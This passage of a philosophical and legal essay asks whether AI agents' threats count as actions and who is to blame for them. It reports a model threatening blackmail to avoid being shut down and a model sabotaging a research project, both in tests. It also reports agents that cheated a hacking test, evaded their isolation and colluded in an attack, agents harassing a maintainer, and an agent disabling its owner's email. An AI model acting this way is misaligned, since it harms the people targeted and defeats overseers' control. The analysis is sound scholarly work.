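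The unified system is harder to identify. An agent's model may run on a company's servers while its files sit on a rented machine, and the operator can replace the model overnight. The agent's goals are also largely other people's. A bacterium that stops avoiding poison dies, whereas an OpenClaw agent keeps running as long as its operator pays for it. A strict biological version of the account might therefore include bacteria but not Alex, while a looser one would include Alex and possibly a thermostat.

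Alex's email counts as an action under the loose minimal account. It also counts under Dennett's account, though some predictions failed. It might count under Davidson's, but nobody has shown that the stated reasons caused the email in the right way. The email is weak evidence of planning in Bratman's sense.

### Moral agency requires more

Even a system that acts for reasons may not deserve blame. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents because they reflect on their own motives and care which ones they act on. Someone can want to send a cruel message and also not want to be the kind of person who sends it.

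An OpenClaw agent that edits its SOUL.md rewrites the text describing its own values, which may resemble this, but the agent doesn't seem attached to either the old values or the new ones. If the operator restored the old file overnight, the agent would presumably follow it just as readily.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that responsibility requires a system to own its outputs as commitments. Keshet claims that language models only map inputs to probable outputs, and that picking among those outputs at random isn't a choice. Keshet is right about randomness, but that doesn't settle whether models choose. An operator can turn most of the randomness off, and the model will still produce a threat in one situation and a polite appeal in another. A complete description in terms of probabilities doesn't by itself rule out choice either, since a neuroscientist might one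 day describe a human brain in similar terms. Keshet's point about commitment is more persuasive, because a model can disown a threat in its next reply without losing anything.

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) call language models "plot extenders". In their view, a model continues the story its context has set up and can't step back from it, find it absurd and take responsibility for a different plan. The essay concludes that the blackmail test isn't evidence of rogue AI, because a truly general intelligence would question its instructions.

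This works better as an argument about blame than about agency. As the essay acknowledges, people also carry out other people's plans without thinking, and they can blackmail someone while doing so. Models also sometimes object to their instructions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did before it sabotaged a fictional research project in tests by Lynch and colleagues. Archer and Suhendra could reply that the objection was just another part of the story, but then it is hard to see what behaviour could count against their view.

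### Is the model playing a part?

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe such threats as role-play. If the prompt describes a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write. The conversation then adds to that description or overwrites it, so a user can steer the model into a very different role, even by accident.

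Shanahan and colleagues included threats of blackmail among their examples. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened to blackmail them, and in other conversations it had said it was in love with them. Shanahan and colleagues traced both roles to familiar stories, as Kutasov and colleagues later did with Claude's blackmail.

They describe the model as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath and no hidden actor choosing parts to suit its own aims. They also warn that comparing the model to an actor with a script is misleading, since the model hasn't settled on one character in advance. At each point, many characters remain compatible with the text so far.

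They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a model to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions, and finally gives up. The model names an object that fits all its answers. If the person regenerates that last reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had picked one at the start. (An agent that first wrote its choice in a private file could stick to it.)

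Alex's threat may work the same way. Given the same inbox, one run ends in blackmail and another in a farewell note. On the role-play view, the inbox is consistent with both a schemer and a loyal employee, and the model ends up playing one of them in each run, so neither run reveals what Alex wanted all along.

One could reply that Kyle's marriage would suffer just as much if the model was only playing a character when it sent the email. Shanahan and colleagues had already made this point, writing that a deceived user who sends money to a real account would find "little consolation" in learning that the agent was only playing a role. They added that once an agent can send email, the difference between really acting for itself and only pretending to starts to look irrelevant.

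Whether a model is playing a role or pursuing its own goal doesn't change the harm, but it does matter for prevention. If a model blackmails people because its prompt resembles a thriller, then changing its name, its instructions or the stories in its training should help. If it has a settled goal of its own, those changes might only make it wait for a better opportunity. The distinction also matters for blame. A stage actor who fires a loaded gun can be at fault because he could have stepped out of his part and checked it. On the role-play view, there is no actor behind the character Alex who could have done the same, so any blame has to fall on the people involved.

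One might try to test the view by looking for behaviour that stays the same across settings. Shanahan and colleagues suggest such tests for falsehoods. When someone regenerates a model's answers, they vary widely if the model is making things up, but little if it is playing an honest character with outdated information. A model playing a dishonest car dealer may also answer consistently in one conversation. An investigator can expose it by posing as a buyer who knows the car's mileage and then as one who knows its age, because it will tell them different lies.

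Researchers could test threats in a similar way. In one version, they might keep the planned shutdown but remove anything that sounds like fiction, making the notice a dull line in a maintenance schedule and the information used as leverage a late tax filing. In another, they could keep the dramatic style but remove any reason for the model to resist. Threats mainly in the second version would support role-play, while threats mainly in the first would support the view that the model was pursuing a goal. Anthropic's tests can't settle this, because removing the planned replacement and the goal conflict also removed most of the drama.

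A model might behave consistently because it plays the same character everywhere, so stable behaviour wouldn't rule out role-play. Developers aim for this consistency when they train a model to behave as one assistant. But if the character appears in every setting, resists attempts to change it and pursues the same aims each time, calling it a role leads to no predictions that calling it a disposition wouldn't. Stable behaviour would therefore be strong evidence against the claim that models simply take up whatever part the prompt suggests, but only weak evidence against the claim that there is no one behind the character.

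Shanahan and colleagues allow for this. They wrote mainly about models before fine-tuning, the later training that shapes an assistant, and said that fine-tuning might blur the line between the simulator and its characters. Shanahan also writes on his Imperial College London page, *Large Language Models*, that future changes could gradually make it legitimate to speak more literally of a model's beliefs. Today's agents have had much more fine-tuning than the models of 2023, so the view probably fits them less well than it fitted Bing.

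### Can something without intentions make a threat?

Some theories of language imply that an AI agent can't be acting on its own when it writes a threat. Speech-act theory studies what people do by speaking, such as promising, warning or ordering. John Searle classed threats with promises, as speech acts that commit the speaker to doing something. Unlike a promise, a threat commits the speaker to doing something to the hearer rather than for them.

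Fraser (1998), in *Threatening Revisited*, concludes that a verbal threat conveys both an intention to do something unwelcome and an intention to intimidate. The full definition, quoted by Christensen (2019) in *Indirect threats as an illegal speech act*, requires the speaker to intend to express both. The same words spoken by a parrot would not meet this definition, and neither would Alex's email if Alex has no intentions.

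Only two of Christensen's own conditions for a threat clearly depend on whether Alex has beliefs and intentions. The speaker must believe that the hearer doesn't want the act, and must intend to carry it out or at least intend the hearer to believe that the speaker means to. The other conditions are that the message mentions a future act, that the hearer believes the speaker can bring it about, and that the message counts as an attempt to intimidate. Alex's email clearly meets the first two of these, and any reader would take it to meet the third.

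Alex can more easily meet the definition in Schiller's *Is that a threat?*, which treats conversation as a game in which each player has choices and payoffs. The point of a threat is to make the other player accept that the game has changed, so that a choice they would have liked now brings retaliation. Schiller notes that the speaker doesn't need any particular communicative intention to do this.

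Suppose that Kyle values wiping Alex at 5 points, keeping it at 0, and exposure of his affair at −15. Before Alex's email, he should wipe it. After the email, he has to estimate the probability *p* that Alex will expose him if he does. Wiping it is now worth 5 − 15*p*, which is negative if *p* is above one third, and Kyle should then give in. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, Alex's intentions, if it has any, would matter to this calculation only if they affected Kyle's estimate of *p*.

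A threat also has to be credible. According to Schiller, a threat is usually credible because carrying it out looks like the threatener's best response or would earn the threatener a useful reputation. Neither reason applies well to a system that is about to be wiped. But Schiller says that seeming irrational can also make a threat credible, and Kyle can hardly rule out that a model with his wife's address and permission to send email will act unpredictably.

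*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) cites Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's view that some speech acts, including commitments and expressions of feeling, are inappropriate for language systems because they lack bodies and a psychology. This is a good reason for developers to train models not to make threats, but it doesn't protect anyone who receives one.

A lack of intentions doesn't make the words meaningless either. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) presents three claims that can't all be true: chatbots produce meaningful language, meaningful language requires an intention to communicate, and chatbots have no such intention. The second claim is the easiest to give up, because Kyle understands what the email says will happen to him without needing a theory of Alex's mind. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) notes that people already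 treat chatbot outputs as questions, recommendations and warnings.

The distinction between a threat and a warning also still applies, at least in part. Christensen says that someone who gives a warning has no influence over the outcome and doesn't want it to happen. It may make no sense to ask what Alex wants, but anyone can check whether Alex controls the outcome. "Your wife may find out if you aren't careful" is probably a threat if the system that writes it can contact her, and a warning otherwise.

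American law takes a similar view of what a threat is. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a stranger had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, and she stopped walking alone and cancelled some performances. The Court held that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, while the speaker's state of mind affects only whether he can be punished.

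So Alex's email is a threat in the sense that matters most to Kyle. It may still lack a speaker who means it, which threats between people normally have. The sensible conclusion is that an agent can make a threat without being a person, and that a victim has good reason to take the threat seriously.

### The dispute over "rogue"

In the summer of 2026, several incidents made "rogue" a standard word for misbehaving agents. In the largest, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in an attempt to cheat on a test of hacking skills. The evaluator METR found that 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them had worked together on the attack.

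Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt in September, calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines and obscures important issues. Other critics are more specific and say the word hides human choices. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, argues that if the public thinks agents act autonomously, human responsibility "dissipates", which is convenient for the companies that build them. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, adds that some of OpenAI's agents had done things the company didn't expect but apparently hadn't blocked. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* cites Associated Press guidance that journalists should explain what a system does and who built it.

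Higgins's distinction is useful because an employee has to break the rules to count as rogue, and surprising the boss isn't enough. By that standard, the ordinary blackmail test didn't show rogue behaviour, since nothing in the prompt prohibited blackmail. The test did show it when researchers told models not to use personal affairs as leverage and some of them used the affairs anyway.

The critics sometimes go too far in the other direction. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Ahmed quotes, said of one case that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". In the AI Security Institute's tests, people gave agents a security task, but nobody told them to invent people and pressure a volunteer. The institute said the behaviour arose "without specific prompting". In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), Seth compares agents to water finding its way down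 a slope. The shape of the ground is enough to predict where water will go, but predicting that an agent will create a second fake account after someone challenges the first is much easier if one knows what it is trying to get approved.

The best argument for describing agents as having goals is that it helps people predict what an agent will do next. A list of every command it ran would be accurate but wouldn't help with that. Such language is also hard to avoid. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios that the agents aren't human but that it is extremely hard to describe the Hugging Face incident without anthropomorphic terms. Even a Techdirt article that argues against such terms refers to "the agents' goal".

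Goal language can also mislead when it goes beyond the evidence. The Institute for Law & AI cites the blackmail results in warning that as AIs get better at pursuing goals strategically, they will by default use the full range of strategies. But after better training, Anthropic's later models stopped blackmailing in that test while remaining very capable of pursuing goals, so what a system does by default depends on how people trained it.

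Writers can reasonably use "tried to", "in order to" and "goal" to describe an agent, because these terms imply predictions that can turn out wrong. It would also be reasonable to reserve "rogue" for an agent that broke an actual instruction. Writers can also mention the people involved in the same sentence. For example, "An agent that researchers had given a hacking task created fake accounts to get its code approved" accurately describes what the researchers and the agent each did.

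### A person can direct an agent that chooses the means

Some sceptics think that agency disappears once the human role is visible. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI Application Really Bully a Human* (2026), written about the matplotlib case before the operator came forward, compares machine autonomy to a spirit that fails to appear at a séance when the lights go on. It sensibly asks who set up the blog, whether a person had prompted the agent to submit code, and whether anyone had told it to react angrily to rejection.

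The blackmail experiments are a good test of this claim because Anthropic published the code, which shows how much of the exercise people designed. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said it was meant to give policymakers "visceral" results. But the instructions contain no order to threaten Kyle, and no human made that decision.

The table divides up the decisions in three cases. The middle column assumes that MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth.

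| Decision | Blackmail test | matplotlib attack | Attack that an operator orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall goal | Researchers | Operator | Operator |
| Use of hostile means | Model | Agent | Operator |
| Evidence and wording | Model | Agent | Mostly the agent |
| Permission to send without review | Researchers | Operator | Operator |

Here "decision" means only that the system's output settled the matter. Humans and machines both appear in every column, so a case need not be classed as either agency or a human workflow. When someone orders an attack, the agent may still decide which old posts to search, which accusation will hurt most and where to publish it, just as a private detective working under a client's instructions still decides whom to follow.

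This division of work makes agents useful. Trent (2026) points out in *Don't Blame the Bot* that programmers used to give software both a goal and a method, while people now often give an agent only the goal. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* similarly compares requests to agents with wishes that a genie grants in surprising ways. In both cases, a person still made the request, even though the agent or genie chose the method.

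Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* goes further and rejects the assumption that agency belongs purely to an individual system. That view fits a hostile post well, since several parties supply parts of the agent that writes it. Researchers can still study the parts separately by changing only the model or only the personality file and seeing which change stops the threats.

Agents also differ in how much they decide. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish several levels of agent and argue that risks to people grow as users give up more control. An operator can return most of the decisions in the table to a person by limiting the agent's tools, prohibiting posts about named people or reading each draft before it goes out. If the operator does none of this, a person has still decided to let the agent choose how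 to reach its goal.

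## Who is to blame when nobody ordered the message?

The operator is usually to blame, for carelessness rather than malice, though the developer and the framework author can deserve blame too. Occasionally nobody is to blame, because everyone took reasonable care and the agent still wrote something vicious. Even then, somebody owes the victim an explanation and a correction.

### Blame, answering and repair

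Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame only if they had enough control over what happened and either knew what they were doing or could have found out. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and couldn't have foreseen the failure. If she had skipped the checks for years, she would be to blame even though she never knew the wheel was loose.

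An operator who didn't order an attack can still be guilty of negligence or recklessness. Skipping the checks is negligence, the failure to take care that one could and should have taken. Recklessness is worse, because a reckless person knows about a risk and takes it anyway.

People can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. His main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver would be callous to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if they already know that he did.

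Kiener bases this on John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but couldn't should take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way. The same idea supports a duty to repair. Someone whose well-trained dog digs up a neighbour's garden should offer to replace the plants, although nobody would think badly of them for what the dog did. Repair for a hostile post could mean correcting it, apologising, removing it or paying for the damage.

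MJ Rathbun's operator gave a partial answer by publishing a statement, but stayed anonymous and apologised only conditionally. The agent's own apology was not enough, because Shambaugh was entitled to hear from the person who set it up. Only that person could explain why it was running unsupervised.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm that seems to call for blame although no human meets the usual conditions for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would create such gaps. His argument has four steps:

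1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict how it will behave.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the operator is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is.
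3. A machine that learns while it runs changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what the machine does as a result.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator has changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias adds that such errors aren't defects, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

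Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who is to blame when an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer of the risk, and a truly autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer accepted a risk by deploying the weapon, much as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target. But the more the weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices. Blaming the weapon makes sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow thinks only something that can suffer can be punished.

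In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have too much autonomy for their commanders to control them fully but too little to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

That conclusion also suggests a way to narrow the gap. If nobody could answer for what a machine will do, people can criticise the decision to deploy it. In the same way, recruiting children to fight is a war crime, whatever the children go on to do. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without advertising the dangers.

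### Why the gap is narrower for a hostile post

Matthias treats prediction as part of control, but an operator who can't predict what an agent will write can usually still decide whether to publish a hostile post.

In Matthias's examples, human supervision is impossible or too expensive. Nobody can steer sixteen elevators in a 90-floor building by hand, and his cancer-diagnosis machine is meant for rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. But a blog post can wait until someone has time to review it, and the 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh takes about five minutes to read. Matthias also argues that society needs learning machines for tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis, but it doesn't need agents that publish unreviewed articles about named volunteers.

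He also dismisses statistical knowledge, because knowing how often a machine fails doesn't rule out errors. But negligence doesn't require predicting a particular event. Someone who drops bricks from a roof is to blame when one hits a passer-by, even if they couldn't have said who it would hit. Likewise, an operator who knows that agents sometimes attack people can be negligent without knowing who the target will be.

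A real gap in blame remains when operators take care. Suppose an operator keeps the default personality file, asks an agent to correct spelling mistakes in a project's documentation, and requires approval for every blog post but not for the short notes that accompany corrections. The agent then insults a maintainer in one of those notes. The operator could have checked the notes too, but few people would call it careless not to. If the developer also tested the model thoroughly, there may be nobody to blame.

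### What the replies to the argument achieve

Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the idea of a responsibility gap and describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarizes Tigard's argument as saying that there is no gap if people can trace responsibility to a human, and that the demand for someone to blame is mistaken if they can't and the machine isn't a suitable target either.

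The first branch works well for careless operators, since negligence can make a person responsible for an outcome they never chose. The second is right that victims' wish for someone to blame doesn't make anyone responsible. But it offers victims very little, and it doesn't help anyone decide how much care was enough.

Tracing responsibility to developers is also difficult. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a 2025 paper on developers' responsibility for neural networks, argues that because these networks are opaque, it is hard to match measures against designers to the harm their network caused. It also argues that debugging a network after it malfunctions doesn't stop developers from releasing unsafe products. In the matplotlib case, outsiders don't even know which developer to ask.

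*Find the Gap* replies to Matthias differently. It notes that people routinely hold each other responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control, and it justifies this partly on the grounds that it helps to make people more responsible. That is a good reason to criticise an operator who never looks at what an agent publishes, because other operators may then start looking, but a poor reason to blame someone who had already taken every sensible precaution and so has nothing to learn.

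Kiener replies that people can answer for a harm without being at fault. He also doubts that anyone would still need blame once there was a fair system for doing this, unless an investigation found fault. This seems right for the operator of the spelling agent. An explanation, an apology and a correction would give the maintainer nearly everything he could reasonably ask for.

Kiener's system works less well for neglect. A victim may want the operator to admit that they should have been watching the agent, and "I'm sorry this happened" doesn't admit that. The system also needs someone who is willing to answer or whom others can compel to answer, and an anonymous operator may be both unwilling and impossible to compel.

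Christian List suggests treating some AI systems like group agents and giving them a form of moral and legal responsibility. A company, for example, is a group agent that can deserve blame for a decision even if no single employee does. But a company also has money, records, a reputation and officers who can speak for it. An OpenClaw agent has only what its operator gives it, and Shambaugh calls the one that attacked him "ephemeral, editable", and easy to duplicate endlessly. Blaming that agent would leave Shambaugh with nobody to compensate him or explain what went wrong, and deleting it would mainly destroy evidence.

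*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* describes a possible progression in which people treat agents first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals. Even treating agents as minors wouldn't excuse operators, since parents have duties to supervise their children. For now, List's comparison is more useful for thinking about developers, which are already group agents. A victim can blame a company for releasing a badly tested model without identifying the engineer who made the mistake.

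### Many hands

In one test by Shapira and colleagues, someone other than an agent's owner asked the agent to protect a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its owner's whole email setup, but the secret could still be recovered. The researchers ask who was at fault, and consider the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who hadn't restricted access, the framework's developers who allowed unrestricted commands, and the company that trained the model.

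When many people each contribute a little to a harm, each of them can point to the others, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to explain what went wrong. But difficulty in finding out who contributed is not evidence that nobody is responsible.

Kiener thinks the real problem is that too many people are responsible. He imagines a self-driving car whose software speeds up when it mistakes a brief gap in the fog for clear weather. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would cause a crash, but together they do, so the engineer and the owner are both responsible. When dozens of people contribute, holding all of them to account becomes impractical, and picking out a few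 seems arbitrary and unjust.

It is reasonable to start with the operator when investigating a hostile post, because the operator could usually have prevented it with the least effort, can correct it fastest, and is most likely to have the interaction log. The log may then show that the developer or a third party is more to blame.

People can also accept responsibility in advance. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* proposes that those who design or use a system can take on responsibility that would otherwise belong to nobody. Kiener likewise argues that it is not unfair to single out someone who has volunteered to answer. An operator could do this by stating on an agent's profile that they will answer for everything it posts.

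### Scapegoats and excuses

The nearest human isn't always the right one to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and this person similarly protects the technology and its makers.

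A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre describes how this could happen to soldiers who supervise armed robots. A soldier who takes too long to approve a robot's decision is insubordinate, but approving it too quickly breaks the rules on careful review. The robot effectively makes the decision, and the soldier is held responsible for it.

Office workers could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a company requires an employee to approve 500 agent-drafted messages an hour, or about one every seven seconds. If the employee approves a defamatory one, it counts as directed output by the usual definition, but most of the blame belongs to whoever set the quota.

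The opposite risk is that people use an agent to avoid blame they deserve. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) argues that accountability is much easier to dodge once a computer makes the decision. If a financial adviser unfairly turns down an applicant, the applicant can ask for reasons and hold the adviser to account, but they probably can't ask a computer for reasons. An article on AIhub argues that appeals to a system's "autonomous nature" hide human choices, and other critics make the same complaint about the word "rogue".

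The excuse that nobody ordered the message is hard to disprove because a person can intervene briefly and leave the agent to do the rest, as Shambaugh acknowledges in Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

To tell a scapegoat from someone making excuses, it helps to ask what the person could have done to prevent the message and what they would have risked by doing it. The employee with the quota could have prevented it only by working too slowly and risking her job. MJ Rathbun's operator chose the models, the permissions and the schedule, released a personality file they identified as their agent's, and could have read the post in five minutes. They were running the agent as an experiment, and no employer set their pace.

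The excuse is therefore a greater danger than scapegoating for hobbyists who run their own agents. Scapegoating is more likely inside companies, where the person watching the agent often didn't choose it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents* warns against looking for a human scapegoat, but also gives an agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility". These claims are compatible if the owner is whoever makes the decisions about the agent, who may not be the person watching it.

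### The defence that MJ Rathbun posted

In the comment describing its operator's guidance, MJ Rathbun's account also argued against holding the operator responsible. It compared the operator to a boss and the agent to an employee, and said that a boss who tells an employee not to repeat something "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". It also claimed that a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee, but an operator can do little more than add a note to a prompt.

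The claim about timing seems backwards, because a boss who urged restraint beforehand took a precaution that a boss who spoke up only afterwards did not. An early warning does show that the boss saw trouble coming, which may make the blame worse. An operator who writes "don't attack maintainers" in a file can't later say that the possibility never occurred to them. But foreseeing a problem and trying to prevent it is still better than doing neither, unless the operator knew that the warning wouldn't work.

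A later correction can reduce the operator's blame for a second attack, but not for the first. It may show that the operator cares, but it also shows that the operator could have given the same guidance a day earlier.

The claim about corrective power is wrong too. An operator can replace the model, remove the posting tool, restore an old personality file, require approval for each post or switch the agent off overnight. No boss has that much control over an employee. The comment also says, "I can only operate within the parameters I was given", which is a reason to ask who set them. Unlike an employee, an agent probably can't take a share of the blame.

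Shambaugh thought the comment was confused about the facts but explained the underlying issues well. That seems generous, since the comment is useful mainly as an example of a bad argument that human operators might also be tempted to use.

### Failing to review, stop or retract

Much of the case against a careless operator concerns what they didn't do. Kiener's account ties responsibility to causing a harm and leaves omissions aside, though he notes that dropping the causal requirement could make even more people responsible. A reasonable rule is that people deserve blame for not acting if they had a duty to act, could have done so without unreasonable difficulty, and knew or should have known that they needed to. The duty distinguishes an operator from the thousands of strangers who also read the attack on Shambaugh and did nothing about it.

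Not reviewing a post is the easiest omission to excuse, because the operator doesn't yet know anything is wrong. An agent may also write dozens of comments a day, and reading them all would defeat the purpose of having it. But an operator can review a small part of the output, such as new blog posts or anything that names a person. MJ Rathbun's operator instead usually told the agent to respond without asking.

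The operator's failure to stop the agent is harder to excuse. By the operator's own account, the agent told them about the angry reaction, so they had reason to think it could attack people. They sent one mild correction and left it running. The agent isn't known to have attacked anyone else, so leaving it running probably did little further harm, but the operator had no good reason to expect that.

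Leaving the post online is the hardest of the three to excuse. Once operators have read an attack, they can add a correction within minutes. Nobody told the agent to write it, but the operators are now choosing to keep it public.

A careful operator would put a correction at the top of the hostile post, ask the victim whether to remove the post, and keep a private copy of the logs. Deleting everything may not be the best repair, because victims may want to preserve the evidence, as Shambaugh did. MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the virtual machine, which probably made it impossible to account fully for the attack.

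Developers and framework authors can also be at fault for what they fail to do, and the standard they must meet rises as they learn more. Letting agents publish without approval was easier to defend in January 2026 than after the attack on Shambaugh in February.

### What each party owes

The table applies these conditions to the six ways a hostile message can come about. Drift and redirection have separate rows because a third party is to blame only for redirection. "Answer" means explaining what happened, and "repair" means correcting the harm as far as possible.

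| Case | Operator | Developer | Framework author | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated text | Knew and chose every word. Deserves full blame; must answer and repair. | Didn't know of the attack and may have supplied no words. Usually owes nothing. | Supplied only the means of posting. Usually owes nothing. | None involved. |
| Ordered attack | Knew and chose the attack, if not the wording. Deserves full blame; must answer and repair. | Knew that people misuse models and controlled how readily this one complies. Deserves some blame if it neglected safeguards. | Could do little, since this operator would have approved the post. Usually owes nothing. | None involved. |
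| Combative configuration | Knew the agent's tone and could have reviewed its posts. Deserves blame for carelessness; must answer and repair. | Knew that prompts can worsen behaviour and controlled the training. Must answer; deserves blame if it tested poorly. | Controlled the defaults and may have suggested the tone. Owes clear warnings and must answer for the defaults. | A person who rejects the agent's work owes nothing. |
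| Harmless task | Had little warning but controlled the permissions. Must answer and repair; deserves blame for skipping cheap precautions. | Was best placed to know how the model behaves unprompted. Must answer; deserves blame for ignoring bad test results. | Controlled whether posts go out unreviewed by default. Must answer for that choice. | None involved. |
| Drift | Could have read the agent's files. Must answer and repair; deserves blame for never looking. | Saw at most the requests sent to its model. Owes tests of long runs. | Chose to let agents edit their own files. Owes operators a way to see the edits. | Other users may have influenced the agent unknowingly. They usually owe nothing. |
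| Redirection | Didn't know of the planted text but controlled who could reach the agent. Must answer and correct the message; deserves blame if access was needlessly open. | Knew that models can mistake data for instructions. Owes warnings and better defences. | Knew the same and controlled the default access. Owes warnings and safer defaults. | Knew and chose the attack. Deserves full blame; must answer and repair. |
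| Human impostor | If the operator is the impostor, the same as for dictated text. If an outsider used the account, owes a correction, and deserves blame only for careless security. | Had no part in the content. Usually owes nothing. | Had no part in the content. Usually owes nothing. | An outside impostor deserves full blame; must answer and repair. |

Developers and framework authors may object that they disclosed the risks. Sparrow accepts this defence for weapons because a buyer who deploys a system despite a known limitation takes on responsibility. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents* similarly holds that a user who accepts a tool's terms becomes responsible for using it safely.

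If a developer warns an operator about a risk, some blame shifts to the operator, because they now know about it. But this is true only if an ordinary operator could understand the warning and act on it. Shambaugh, the victim, never agreed to anyone's terms, so an agreement between an operator and a developer can't cancel what either of them owes him.

The developer of a downloadable model usually has no control over it after release, and may also offer this as a defense. But the developer knew beforehand that it would lose control, which is a reason to test the model more carefully before releasing it. Failing to do so can be negligent.

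### Why blame doesn't have to add up to 100%

Kiener argues that blaming the developer need not let the operator off, because there is no fixed amount of blame to share out, as people often assume. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". For example, if two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal, each is fully responsible for the death.

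Hostile posts more often resemble the car in the fog, where several contributions were all necessary. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that a combative file raises an agent's rate of attacks from one in 10,000 rejections to one in 1,000, and that a better-trained model would bring the rate back down even with that file. The operator alone could then have prevented nine out of ten attacks, and so could the developer. These shares add up to 180%, so they can't be parts of a single total. Even if the developer failed to train the model properly, the operator could still have chosen a milder file.

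One party's conduct can reduce another's blame if it changed what the other knew or could control. A stranger who skilfully impersonates an owner deceives the agent and leaves the owner little chance to step in. A framework author who hid a risky default would give operators a similar excuse. In both cases, the excuse is the lack of knowledge or control, so it would be just as good if the cause had been a software fault that nobody could have prevented.

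Unlike blame, the repair owed to a victim has a limit. If a hostile post cost someone $3,000 in lost work, the people responsible should pay $3,000 between them, even if each deserves serious blame. They may disagree about how to divide the bill, but the victim shouldn't have to wait for them to settle it before someone corrects the post.

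## Who is legally liable for an agent's threats and false accusations?

A person who orders an agent to make a threat or a false accusation is liable, much as if they had typed it themselves. If nobody ordered a threat, probably nobody is guilty of blackmail, because blackmail requires a guilty intention. But an operator can still have to pay damages for defamation if the agent makes a false accusation nobody ordered, because carelessness is often enough for liability. Developers may also be liable, but courts have settled little about when.

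### Blackmail without a blackmailer

In England, the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with the aim of gaining something or causing someone else a loss. The Act limits gain and loss to money or other property, so a demand to merge code or cancel a shutdown might not be blackmail even if a human made it. A US federal extortion law covers threats to someone's reputation sent across state lines, but only if the sender intends to extort money or something else of value.

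Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that requirements like these will leave some crimes by agents without an offender. In his first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user who wrote the prompt nor the developer who built the agent intended a crime. The agent carried out the scheme, but the law treats it as software, which can't have a guilty mind. A conviction requires a person who both took part in the crime and had the required state of mind, and here there isn't one.

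Krook mentions blackmail only briefly, but the argument applies to it too. Suppose an operator asks an agent to collect an unpaid invoice. The agent finds evidence that the customer is having an affair, and threatens to tell his wife unless he pays. The operator wanted the money but neither made the threat nor knew about it, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that they intended to blackmail anyone.

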